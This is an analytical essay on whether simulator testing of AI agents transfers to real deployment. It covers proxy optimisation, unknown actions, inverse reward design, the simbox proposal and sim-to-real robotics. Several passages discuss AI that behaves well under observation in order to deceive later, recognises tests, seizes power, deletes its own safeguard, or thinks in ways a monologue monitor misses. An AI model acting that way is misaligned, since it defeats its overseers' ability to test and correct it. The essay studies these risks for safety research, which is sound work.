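A simple theorem shows that if the process settles anywhere, every attribute outside the proxy is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some room under the constraint, and use that room to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then increase, so the process would not have settled.

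That is not always a disaster. In the example people still end up with 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger theorem, that for any level of utility, however low, full optimisation of the proxy ends at or below that level. It needs four conditions:

- The proxy never changes.
- The robot optimises it completely.
- For every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
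- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof considers the states that are both possible and acceptable. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still raise the score by sacrificing a little more of an omitted attribute, if that attribute is still above its floor. Any higher-scoring state is by definition unacceptable, and a robot that optimises completely ends up in one.

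The compactness condition matters because it excludes some harmless cases. If people valued two goods equally and the robot could always swap one unit of the first for one unit of the second, it could go on swapping for ever without making anyone worse off. The condition holds when, for example, each extra unit of a good adds less and less value relative to the other goods given up for it. This describes many things people want fairly well, but the floors are harder to judge. If the worst that warehouse robots could do to staff was to make them wait, the floor would be high and the loss small. The theorem does not show where the floors are in a particular warehouse.

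Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. A simulator without a walkway imposes this restriction by accident, because the agent has no way to change how safe the staff are. The omission makes the score a good measure of value inside the simulator, where delivering more parcels really is better.

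### Whether the agent finds the missing action

The warehouse agent does no harm until it discovers the walkway. *MDPs with Unawareness*, by Joseph Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena, gives conditions under which an agent can expect to make such discoveries. Halpern, Rong and Saxena add an "explore" action to the ordinary MDP. It leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent did not know about. D(j, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds, given that j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed.

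How D changes with t depends on the kind of search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as the unexplored surface shrinks. A mathematician looking for a proof may become less hopeful with every failure, because there may be no proof. Random trials in a fixed, finite set of possibilities have the same chance of success every time.

Whether the agent can learn a nearly optimal policy depends on the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + ..., where the first 1 in each term means that a single action remains to be found. If the sum is infinite, there is an algorithm that learns such a policy, in a time that depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum is finite and no attempt to find the action is certain to succeed, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn one.

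In one of their examples, D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability of finding nothing in t attempts is then (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 75% after one attempt, 54.5% after ten and 50.05% after a thousand, and never falls below one half. The agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what its reward is, but this doesn't help because the agent doesn't know what the action is.

This limits what a tester can learn from a fruitless search. Suppose an engineer assigns a probability of one half to the existence of a missing action, and the search has the discovery probabilities of this example. Even an endless run of failures lowers that probability only to one third. Searching the simulator for an action it does not contain is useless, because every attempt has zero chance of finding it.

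The theorems treat a missing action as a missed opportunity, and "optimal" means optimal by the reward function in the model. An agent rewarded for parcels learns to act nearly optimally by learning to use the walkway, so the condition that guarantees its success also guarantees trouble for the staff. The learning algorithm in the paper also assumes that an action gives the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it enough to learn otherwise. This makes exploration efficient, but it sends the agent towards whatever its designers know least about.

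*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020), a later paper by the same researchers, narrows the search to useful actions. It counts an action as useless if it destroys the robot, leaves it out of control or changes nothing. A robot is aware of a useful action if somebody has programmed it in or the robot has simulated it, so a humanoid that has only walked, in reality and in simulation, is unaware of running. The researchers had a humanoid robot learn to walk by exploring, and it found forward and backward gaits, some of them nothing like human walking. Their definition is sensible for that purpose, but it concerns only what happens to the robot, so a shortcut through a crowded walkway would count as useful.

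### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes nearly the opposite attitude to the unknown. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The real terrain also includes lava, but her reward assigns no sensible value to it, and the robot drives in.

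Their remedy is to have the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants only for the setting in which she wrote it. She chose that reward because it produced good behaviour on grass and dirt. A reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her choice is not evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

Formally, let w* be the weights in the true reward and w̃ the weights in the one Alice wrote. The model assumes that

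P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the true value, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training setting).

The number β represents how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule uses β to give a probability for each possible w*, given the w̃ she wrote.

In the warehouse example, the company wrote a reward of 1 per parcel and 0 per injury. An alternative is 1 per parcel and −1,000 per injury. No injury can occur in the simulator, so both rewards produce the same behaviour there, and the company's choice is not evidence for one over the other. If the agent gave the alternative a probability of 10% beforehand, that probability stays at 10%.

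If the agent maximises average reward, it values the walkway at 14 − 0.1 × 20 = 12, more than the aisles, so it takes the walkway and somebody gets hurt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner, which judges each option by its reward under the worst reward function the agent still considers possible. By that standard the walkway is worth −6 and the aisles 10, so the agent stays in the aisles.

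They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had lava on 5% of the squares. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava. One that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot received only 50 numerical features per square. The results were worse when the reward depended on a classifier that first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. With several lava squares on the map, there was a good chance the classifier would label at least one as the target.

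The paper acknowledges that the method has a drawback. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid valuable things, such as pots of gold, as well as dangerous ones, such as lava. If the walkway were always empty, the cautious agent would give up 4 parcels an hour for no benefit. Somebody must also choose a fallback for the agent to use when every option looks doubtful. Staying put may be fine for a warehouse robot but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

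More importantly, the true reward has to be among the candidates. The agent can be cautious about injuries only if it can represent injuries or features that go with them. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several training settings and combines them into one estimate. With more settings, it is more likely that at least one has a walkway. If none does, combining the rewards provides no evidence about injuries.

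### The safety test objection

An obvious reply is to test more rigorously. The philosopher John Danaher called this the safety test objection and considered it a forceful objection to predictions of AI catastrophe. In a summary that Arbital quotes, he says people could have an AI "empirically tested in a constrained environment before being released into the wild", and that doing this rigorously should ensure that the AI poses no existential risk.

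Yudkowsky thinks the plan can fail in several ways before missing options become an issue. The fastest team may be the least careful. The constrained environment may leak, as it has for some software agents since he wrote. Or no AI that anyone knows how to build may pass, in which case somebody eventually lowers the standard. He compares that last case to generating random programs and keeping those that sort a list correctly, which in practice keeps none. Unlike these objections to how people would carry out the tests, the objection from missing options applies even to a perfectly run test.

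Danaher saw a problem with accepting such arguments. If an AI might be behaving well only in order to turn on people later, it seems that no empirical evidence could ever rule this out. Yudkowsky agreed that observing short-term behaviour could not rule it out. He compared the AI to a stranger who promises a billion dollars on Wednesday in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not show whether he is honest, because an honest person and a con man would both hand them over. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and here it is about equally likely under both. Better evidence would have to come from something other than short-term behaviour, such as a permanent record of the AI's reasoning that would capture its first thought of hiding something.

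Danaher later compared this worry to sceptical theism, the position that any apparent evil, such as malaria, might serve a good purpose that God has and people cannot see. Yudkowsky replied that the two differ because anyone who imagines being a con man can predict the warm handshake, but nobody would have predicted malaria from the existence of a benevolent God.

Their exchange is about deception, but the warehouse agent hides nothing. Its tests also have a likelihood ratio of one to one, because the aisles are the only route in the simulator. Danaher's complaint is much weaker here, because an engineer who suspects that the agent ignores injuries can add the walkway and the staff to the simulator and find out the same afternoon.

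His complaint does apply to the vaguer claim that there may always be some option nobody has listed. No finite series of tests can refute that claim, so it shouldn't count for much without a reason to expect such options. There is little reason to expect them for a robot bolted to the floor of a locked cell, but a good deal of reason for an agent that can write programs and use the internet.

### Before and after

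Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the argument for the most extreme case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, argues that an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but that after some point it could do so if it preferred to. Engineers can test their methods safely only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on their first real trial.

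The website's example is a co-worker called Bob, whom somebody proposes to make dictator of a country. As a trial, Bob first becomes mock dictator of his town. He behaves well, but this is weak evidence for two reasons. The townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job, so he has a motive to behave. He also has no army to send against a parliament, so even if he were entirely sincere, the trial would not show what he would do with one. Sending an army is a missing action in the sense of the warehouse example.

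Testers could fake the missing option by making an AI believe that it could seize power, then see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that people can fool in this way is less capable than the one they are worried about. Being told about a weapon is also different from having built one and understood it in detail. To predict the more capable AI's behaviour from that of the one that was fooled, engineers need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody can test that theory in the conditions that matter. Fake options can still be useful. In the warehouse, a simulated walkway with simulated staff would be a very good test of an agent that could not tell it was simulated, but it becomes a poorer test as agents get better at telling.

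People who hold this view accept that a first attempt can succeed. Engineers have sometimes succeeded with space probes that they could not test under mission conditions, because they understood the relevant theory very well. But even a well-understood theory can fail outside the range in which people have tested it. Newton's mechanics passed almost every test for two centuries, yet it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small discrepancies, such as one in the orbit of Mercury.

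How far this applies to a system depends on whether its new options arrive all at once and whether their effects can be reversed. A company can start warehouse robots in one building at low speed, and it can still stop them if they injure someone. The before-and-after argument concerns options that leave nobody able to stop the system.

### Fixed goals, strong optimisation and values never learned

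The case for treating omissions as a different kind of problem is strongest when the agent's goal stays fixed, it optimises hard and it never acquired the missing value, but each of these conditions may not hold.

Goals can often be revised. If the warehouse agent uses the walkway for 2,000 hours and nobody intervenes, the result is −12,000, compared with 20,000 if it uses the aisles. Suppose the company instead bars robots from the walkway after the first injury, which happens on average after 50 hours. Those 50 hours are worth −300 and the remaining 1,950 are worth 19,500, so the total is 19,200. Someone has still been hurt unnecessarily, but by the company's own accounting, nearly all of the loss in the first case came from leaving the score uncorrected.

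Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a theorem to the same effect. Each small step can leave people better off if they regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. The theorem assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, draws a comparison with business contracts, which are also nearly always incomplete. The parties often plan from the start to renegotiate once they know more.

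Correction depends on people noticing the harm in time. An injury on a walkway is hard to miss, but a slow decline in the well-being of an online community might take years to show up. Nobody can correct anything after the kind of event Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

An AI system may also optimise only weakly. The recommendation system did most good when it was halfway to its optimum, and the theorem about arbitrarily low utility applies only to robots that reach their optimum. A policy that chooses among movements people have demonstrated, like the best robot hands in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, will not discover a walkway that no demonstrator used. Some AI systems may not behave coherently enough to count as maximising one utility function, though Arbital assumes for simplicity that they do. However, the warehouse agent doesn't need to be a strong optimiser, because it only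 has to try one new route and detect that the parcel count went up. Experiments are needed to show whether more capable agents make such mistakes more or less often, since an agent that is better at finding shortcuts may also be better at foreseeing injuries.

The premise about values is the hardest to settle. The simulated tests could not distinguish an agent that gives weight to injuries from one that does not, so a perfect record in the aisles is not evidence that the agent is careful or that it is careless. An engineer has to judge instead from how the agent was trained. If it learned everything from parcel scores in an empty simulator, nothing in its training rewarded it for avoiding people, and any tendency to do so would be luck. If it started as a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, that writing at least included the idea that running people over is bad, and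 later training may have reinforced it.

Yudkowsky answers that knowing what people value is different from acting on it, and that a system does not come to act on those values just by becoming more intelligent. That seems logically right, but it does not establish how often the training that developers actually use produces both the knowledge and the behavior. No number of aisle tests can show this either.

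## The view that simulated worlds should test designs, not finished agents

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes using simulated worlds to test designs for agents. LOVE stands for "learning others' values or empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox, a closed artificial world that contains no information about ours. Agents grow up in the simbox, and observers score how well each one treats the others. If the agents behave badly, the developers change the design and raise a new population. When a design does well, they use it to train a new agent in the real world. Because the tested agents never leave the simbox, the developers don't have to show that those agents' good behaviour will carry over, as a company would if it tested a warehouse agent in a simulator and then installed the same agent in the warehouse.

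By artificial general intelligence (AGI), Cannell means AI that can learn about as wide a range of things as a person. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong of *the shard theory alignment scheme*, a plan for giving a language model chosen values, he called the part that would carry over the "seed". The seed is the architecture and all the program code, but not the trained weights, which are the numbers that learning sets. He guessed in 2022 that the seed of an AGI would be about 100,000 lines of code. He said that anyone with the seed of the language model GPT-3 and a copy of the internet's text could train their own GPT-3 for a few million dollars, while the AI company DeepMind was spending about $500 million a year on research and development. On these figures, most of the work goes into finding a design, so that is where developers most need to be able to fail safely.

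### Moving an agent and moving a design

T(d, w) is the agent that results from training design d in world w, and S(a, w) is how well agent a treats others in world w. An ordinary test takes one agent, a = T(d, sim), and measures S(a, sim) in the hope that S(a, real) will be similar. Cannell would measure S(T(d, sim), sim) in the hope that S(T(d, real), real) will be similar. Both extrapolate from the simulation to the real world, but Cannell also extrapolates from one agent to another trained from the same design.

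On this view, the simulator tests a design, and a new agent built to that design then learns in the world where it will act. An agent trained in a warehouse simulator without staff knows nothing about staff. But if its design makes it learn what those around it want, a new agent trained in the real warehouse would learn that people don't want to be run over. To test such a design, the simulator only needs to contain somebody whose wishes the agent can learn.

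A later LessWrong post also proposes a simbox but would release the tested agent itself. The agent would then learn that its makers had deceived it about the nature of reality and had shut down many of its predecessors. The post concedes that the agent might want revenge, and suggests having people play cruel characters in the simulation to check that agents stay loyal when mistreated. A commenter objected that raising a thinking being in a false world might be deeply unethical. Transferring only the design to the real world does not answer that objection, but it means that nobody has lied to the released agent about where it is.

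### Omissions on purpose

Cannell's simulated world would have no computers, and its inhabitants would never have heard of AI or developers. It would also have what he calls dualistic physics, in which minds are not made of matter, so no inhabitant could examine a brain or build a machine that thinks.

These omissions are partly meant to make the test more reliable. An agent that doesn't know about the observers has no reason to behave well for their benefit, so its good behaviour is better evidence than the con man's five-dollar bills. The omissions also limit the damage when a design fails. Cannell compares the situation to testing nuclear weapons on a planet so crowded that the only choices are to blow up inhabited cities or use computer simulations.

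His tests include the most dangerous option, seizing power. They range from simple tests of empathy to whole histories in which many agents compete and cooperate in a harsh world until one or a few have absolute power. A winner might then have to decide whether to sacrifice itself to bring all the others back to life with full power over their world. Magic stands in for technology. Conquest alone would not count as failure, because a well-meaning agent might take over to stop a worse one, so the observers would look at what it does next. This is a better test than making Bob mock dictator of his town, because the agent has real power over everything it knows.

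Cannell expects observers to read the agents' thoughts as well. He argues that an AGI that can talk will probably have an inner monologue, which overseers can record and search. He estimates that a brain would save only about 10% by switching off its language production, so the safeguard would add little overhead. John Wentworth, another participant in the discussion, replied that he can turn his own monologue off and that it never includes most of his mental images, urges and flinches. He accepted that a monologue need not make a mind less efficient, but observers who relied on one would still miss much of what the mind was doing.

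The plan does not fit how companies build their leading models today, because they first train them on an enormous amount of human writing, including discussions of how people test AI. The later post suggests paying people to write a separate library for the simulated world with help from language models, and having three others check each text for facts about the real world.

### Learning whatever others value

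The omissions in the previous section did harm because the designers fixed the agent's goal in advance. Cannell wants a design that finds out what the agents around it value and then promotes that. He would test it among many kinds of agents with different values, so that humans would be just one more kind.

Domain randomisation can vary values as well as physical properties such as friction. Suppose the villagers in one simulated world like music and those in another like quiet. A design that always produces music lovers does well in the first and badly in the second. If a coin toss decides what the villagers like in each of ten worlds, a design that always produces the same taste has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of pleasing them all. A design that succeeds in all ten almost certainly produces agents that learn from the villagers what they like.

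The alternative to learning values is to increase empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions influence its own future. It is usually defined as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing the actions. If each action has only one possible result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A prisoner in a locked cell can reach one place, so his empowerment is 0 bits. If somebody unlocks the door and he can reach eight places, it rises to 3 bits. An agent that wants to empower him will therefore open the door without knowing where he wants to go. It might also give matches to a toddler, so empowerment is only a rough substitute for what is good for someone.

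Cannell considers empowerment a simple and universal principle, like learning by prediction. He thinks human altruism is similarly general, and that this explains why people sympathise with animals and even imaginary beings.

A commenter in the discussion of *the shard theory alignment scheme* doubted that such principles are simple. A crude animatronic robot strongly strikes him as an agent, although it isn't one, and an AGI that tried to empower such robots would be doing the wrong thing. The simulated world may make this problem look easier than it is. When minds are separate from matter, the program specifies who has a mind, and observers could use that to check whether an agent wastes its help on scripted characters. In reality, the agent would have to decide about animals, companies and chatbots, and people disagree about some of those.

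### The same seed in another world

The same commenter strongly favours sandbox tests before release but thinks they are not enough. Developers might run the seed in the sandbox and get an AGI that behaves well, then run the same seed with access to the real world and get a dangerous one.

Cannell agrees that the simbox is not enough, and likens it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image-recognition programs. Somebody still had to invent a design that worked, but ImageNet let researchers find out which designs did. He says the remaining task is to create scenarios varied enough to cover what the near future might bring. He thinks this is in some ways easier than simulating a nuclear weapon, because the exact physics can matter a great deal for a weapon, while intelligence and alignment are much the same across universes with very different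 physics.

He is probably right that friction matters less here than it does for a robot hand, because betraying a neighbour is much the same act on any surface. But the simulated world also differs from ours in what agents can do to one another, and that could well affect how they learn to treat one another.

The comparison with ImageNet also leaves out the testing that follows retraining. When researchers take a design that did well on ImageNet and train it to read X-rays, they hold back some labelled X-rays and test the new network on those. They lose little if it fails. The first AGI trained on the real world would need a similar check, but by then it could have read about simboxes and learned to recognise a test.

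More tests in the same world don't help much either. The later post argues that an agent which does what people want in a million out of a million simulated situations will probably do so outside. But those situations may all come from one training run in one world, in which case they are only one test of the design. If a design succeeds in 20 independently built worlds, its failure rate across such worlds could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes successes in about 300 worlds. The post estimates that a run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million each, 300 runs would cost $30 billion. The calculation also treats our world as a random draw from the simulated ones, which it can't be if they all lack computers.

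### Small worlds and missing programs

A reviewer of Cannell's proposal worried that early tests might use simulated physics that supports only village-sized societies, and that an agent that sees few resources may be less ambitious than it would be in our world.

An agent that cares only about its own wealth might earn 10 by cooperating with its neighbours. If it tries to take over instead, it has a one in ten chance of winning all the wealth in its world and otherwise gets nothing. In a village worth 50, the attempt is worth 5 on average, so the agent cooperates and looks kind. In a country worth 5,000, the attempt is worth 500, so the agent tries to take over. A test can distinguish this agent from a kind one only if the simulated world is worth more than 100.

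Cannell answered that large worlds take relatively little computing to simulate if the physics is simple, because most of the computing goes on the agents' minds. A single high-end graphics processor is roughly fast enough to run a human-level mind but has far too little memory, so the efficient method is to train a large population of agents that share most of their weights. Scripted characters can fill out the society, and video games already generate enormous landscapes automatically. The reviewer remained sceptical that large populations would be so easy to create.

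Land alone would also not give an ambitious agent enough opportunity. Much of what such an agent could gain in our world comes from technology, so the simulated magic would have to offer comparable gains. Observers could test an agent raised in a village by giving it absolute power, but that would not show what the same design learns in a world where seeking power benefits an agent from the start.

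The lack of programming in a simulated world is harder to fix. A commenter on the later post asked what would happen when a system from such a world entered one with programming, and doubted the tests would reveal much about this. The author replied that a system that always behaves well in the simulation has probably learned to do what people want, in which case being able to program would change nothing. The author admitted this could be wrong, but thought the tests would at least eliminate designs that fail even without programming.

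Another commenter suggested letting the inhabitants program through magic. The author feared this would give them clues that they live in a computer, and preferred to try it only on designs that had already succeeded without it.

Programming matters here partly because it could let an agent alter minds, including its own, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example that deletes its safeguard. Tests in a world with dualistic physics can't show whether an agent would preserve its own concern for others. The reviewer had a related worry that an AGI might persuade people it was making the right choices about mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, when it was not. The reviewer called an AGI's handling of uploading a key test of the proposal. Cannell agreed that this was a key test and that it would be hard to simulate without physics that allows computing. He expected AGIs that had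 done well in simboxes to be no more dangerous with uploading technology than humans who developed it themselves.

### An experiment that would test the assumption

For the plan to work, whether a design produces considerate agents must depend on what the simulated and real worlds share, such as the presence of others with their own aims, and not much on what the simulated worlds leave out.

Developers could test this on a small scale. They might choose four features: resources worth fighting over, tools that agents can program, places where nobody is watching, and ways to alter another agent's mind. They would build four worlds that each lack a different feature, and a fifth that has all four. They would then train one design from scratch several times in each of the first four worlds and score how the agents treat one another.

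If the agents do well, the developers can move them into the fifth world to see whether finished agents transfer. They would have to train new agents from scratch in the fifth world to find out whether the design transfers. Cannell's plan could still work if the moved agents failed, but it requires the new agents to succeed.

Each of the first four worlds leaves out a different one of the four features, and the fifth has all four. If the design succeeds in the first four worlds and fails in the fifth, the most likely explanation is that the failure occurs only when all four features are present. Cannell's worlds are less varied because they all lack computers. A fairer test of his plan would therefore leave programming out of every training world and include it only in the last world.

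No experiment like this appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Small agents in simple games would be enough for a first attempt. If the design failed there, it would be strong evidence against the plan, but success would be weaker evidence for it, since small agents might never learn to do much with the programmable tools.

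## Does a more capable system transfer better or worse?

A more capable system is better at finding and carrying out ways to reach a goal, including ways its designers did not list. This can help it cope with whatever the simulator left out, but it can also lead to behaviour that nobody has tested.

### A fixed formula on a real road

A basic lane-keeping controller steers in proportion to the car's offset from the centre of the lane and its heading error, which is the angle between the car and the lane. For example, it might correct by 2 degrees for each metre of offset plus 0.5 degrees for each degree of heading error. If the car is 0.4 metres too far left and points 1 degree to the left, the controller steers 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 degrees to the right. Given the same measurements, it steers by the same amount in the simulator, on a motorway and on ice.

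The formula's steering angle can still be wrong for the real road. Suppose a steady crosswind turns the car left as strongly as 0.6 degrees of steering would. The car drifts until the formula gives 0.6 degrees to the right, which happens 0.3 metres left of centre, and it stays there. In a narrow lane that could be dangerous. But the wind cannot change the formula, so an engineer can compute the steering angle for every offset and heading before release, and then only has to find out how the real car responds to those angles. With a flexible system, the engineer also has to find out what the system will do.

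A neural network whose weights no longer change is a fixed formula too, though a much more complicated one. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how such networks behave beyond their training data. The networks consisted mainly of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Outside the training range, the predictions quickly became straight lines along any direction away from the origin, and a fitted line always explained more than 99% of the variation. Xu and colleagues also proved this for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width.

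Most relationships in the world are not straight lines. A car that needs 14 metres to brake from 50 km/h needs 56 metres from 100 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A network that learned from speeds up to 50 km/h and then continued in a straight line at the slope it had reached would predict 42 metres from 100 km/h.

The lane-keeping formula is easier to learn because it is linear in both inputs. In the idealised case, a network can learn it for all inputs from four well-chosen examples, one for each direction of offset and of heading error. In the experiments, networks also extrapolated linear formulas well when the training data covered every direction. Errors were much larger when some inputs took only one sign or when one input never changed. A simulator with an omission creates this last condition. If the virtual road is always dry, the network's input for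 ice stays at zero, and training does not determine how the network responds when that input changes.

Good extrapolation came largely from what people already knew about the task, and more flexibility did not reliably help. Networks built from squaring units extrapolated a quadratic formula well with two layers but badly with four, because the extra layers produce higher powers. Graph networks, which work on points and the links between them, could find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training, but only when their designers had built in the right non-linear step.

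Fixed formulas and learning systems also differ less than they seem to. Engineers often give a lane-keeping controller a third term, which adds up past offsets and steers against the total. In the crosswind, the total grows while the car is left of centre, so the steering increases until the car returns to the middle. The controller has adjusted to a wind it does not measure without any change to its formula, but it can adjust only how hard it steers back to the centre of the lane.

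### Robots that adjusted to reality

Machine learning can produce much richer adjustments of the same kind. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the AI company OpenAI trained a policy to control a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. The training used a form of domain randomisation that automatically widens the range of variation as the policy improves. The policy's memory kept changing during use, although its weights did not.

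An easier task was to turn a block to one requested position after another, and the score was the number of successes in a row, up to 50. Each policy had 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Variation chosen by hand, about 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically widened variation, about 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
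| Automatically widened variation, longer and larger run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies had the same training time and settings apart from the variation, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. More variety slightly lowered performance in simulation but gave about five times as many successes in reality. A developer who looked only at the simulated scores would have chosen the policy that did worse in reality.

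For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and a robot hand turned them. In ten real trials, the best policy, using sensors inside the cube, managed the equivalent of solving a half-scrambled cube 60% of the time and a fully scrambled one 20% of the time. When it had to read the faces with cameras instead, those rates fell to 20% and zero.

Akkaya and colleagues tested the role of memory in simulation. The hand took about 4 seconds to flip the cube once it had settled in, roughly 1.6 seconds less than for its first flip. Awkward starting positions explain part of that difference, but erasing the memory partway through slowed the hand again. When the researchers disabled a joint, failures rose sharply, then became less frequent as the trial continued. A separate small network could also predict from the memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger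 or smaller than average. It is reasonable to infer that the policy also used memory to adapt to the real hand, since it had no other way to identify how that hand differed from the simulated ones.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, gave a four-legged robot an explicit mechanism for adjusting to its conditions. In the simulator, a network compressed 17 facts about conditions such as friction, load and motor strength into eight numbers, and the walking policy learned to use them. A second network then learned to estimate those eight numbers from the last half second of movement. The real robot cannot measure friction directly, but on slippery ground its legs move differently from what the policy commanded.

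The robot never fell or got stuck in trials on sand, mud and tall grass. It succeeded in 70% of trials on steps along a hiking trail, 80% on piles of cement and pebbles, and 90% on an oily plastic sheet. It had not trained on stairs, sinking ground or vegetation. In simulated tests, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with the estimates and 52.1% without them. A policy trained simply to tolerate all the variation succeeded 62.4% of the time, and one that received the true conditions succeeded 76.2% of the time.

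These results are good evidence that transfer can succeed even when the simulator omits a feature. The robot did not need stairs in its simulator because it had learned on uneven ground to respond to the way stairs disturb its legs. However, most of the real tests had few trials and measured only whether the robot or hand completed its task.

### What the adjustment costs a tester

When the robot stepped onto the oil, its estimate of the conditions changed and its knee torque rose slightly, and both stayed that way while it crossed. An engineer who had tested it only on a dry floor would not have seen this gait. The engineer can manage this problem for this robot by varying the eight numbers in the simulator and watching what the policy does, but a system that can add new actions has no such short list to vary.

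Learning also weakens the simulation lemma's guarantee, because the lemma compares a policy in the simulator with the same policy in reality, and learning changes the policy. One can treat the learning rule and everything the system has learned as parts of a single larger policy, whose state includes all its past experience. The lemma then applies again, but the simulator has to reproduce every experience that could change the system's behaviour, including the discovery of a missing action.

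Whether the adjustment is welcome depends on its goal. The hand adjusted so that it could turn a cube, and nobody minds how it does that. The warehouse agent adjusts in order to move more parcels, so it does more harm than good once it finds the staff walkway.

How soon the agent finds the walkway depends on its capability. If it tries things at random, its chance of finding the walkway is the same every hour, as *MDPs with Unawareness* notes for random tests. If that chance is p, the probability of discovery within n hours is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% an hour, the agent has a 21% chance of finding the walkway in a 24-hour trial in the real warehouse and a 99% chance in 500 hours of use. The table compares a weaker and a stronger agent, counting the trial as part of the 500 hours.

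| Chance of discovery per hour | Found during the 24-hour trial | Found within 500 hours | Missed in the trial but found within 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 39% | 37% |
| 1% | 21% | 99% | 78% |
| 10% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 8% |

A more capable agent shows the new behaviour sooner, sometimes soon enough for the trial to catch it. The last column shows how often the trial gives false confidence. This peaks at about 82%, for an agent with a 0.6% chance per hour of showing the new behaviour. Upgrading an agent from 0.1% to 1% therefore makes the trial much more misleading, but upgrading it further to 10% makes the trial quite informative.

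A longer trial also helps. If the agent has a 1% chance of making the discovery each hour, the company needs a 299-hour trial to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the hourly chance is 10%, 29 hours is enough. The company could also run copies of the agent in twenty warehouses for a day, as long as the copies search independently.

The constant chance matters a great deal here, because an agent that tries its most promising ideas first becomes less likely to succeed with each attempt. In the example from *MDPs with Unawareness* where the total chance of success never reaches one half, the agent finds the action within 24 attempts 48% of the time, so a short trial reveals nearly everything it will ever find. Whether the chance is constant or falling, the trial only works if somebody checks the routes as well as the parcel count.

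### Stronger search inside the simulator

Capability also affects which policy training selects in the simulator, because a stronger training method can compare more candidates. With more candidates, the simulator's random errors inflate the top score more, even if all the policies are equally good. Scoring the winner again in the same simulator does not remove this selection error, because the same errors recur. Testing the winner in real trials or in a simulator with different faults would remove it.

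A stronger search can produce a better policy even when its selection error is larger. Suppose the candidates' real values and the simulator's errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-looking of 10 candidates then has an average score of 2.2 and an average real value of 1.1. For the best-looking of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search finds a policy about twice as good, but the gap between its score and its real value also doubles.

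When a simulator's errors are rare but large, searching more policies can give a worse result. Suppose the simulator scores most policies exactly right, and their values again have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One policy in 1,000 exploits a fault, scores 100 and is worth −10 in reality. Choosing the top scorer from 10 policies gives an average real value of about 1.4, so a developer who had tried only small searches would have had little warning that choosing from 1,000 gives about −5.1. The average falls because the larger group contains an exploit 63% of the time.

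Stronger optimisation can improve or ruin real performance, depending on the kind of error it can exploit. Yu and colleagues' robot hands seem closer to the harmful case, since their real success rate halved after unrestricted training in simulation.

### When larger networks did worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents of different strengths on deliberately flawed scores, called proxy rewards, in four simulated settings: motorway traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. For each proxy, they also defined a true reward that the agents never received. They varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

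| Setting | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall with larger networks? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
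| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
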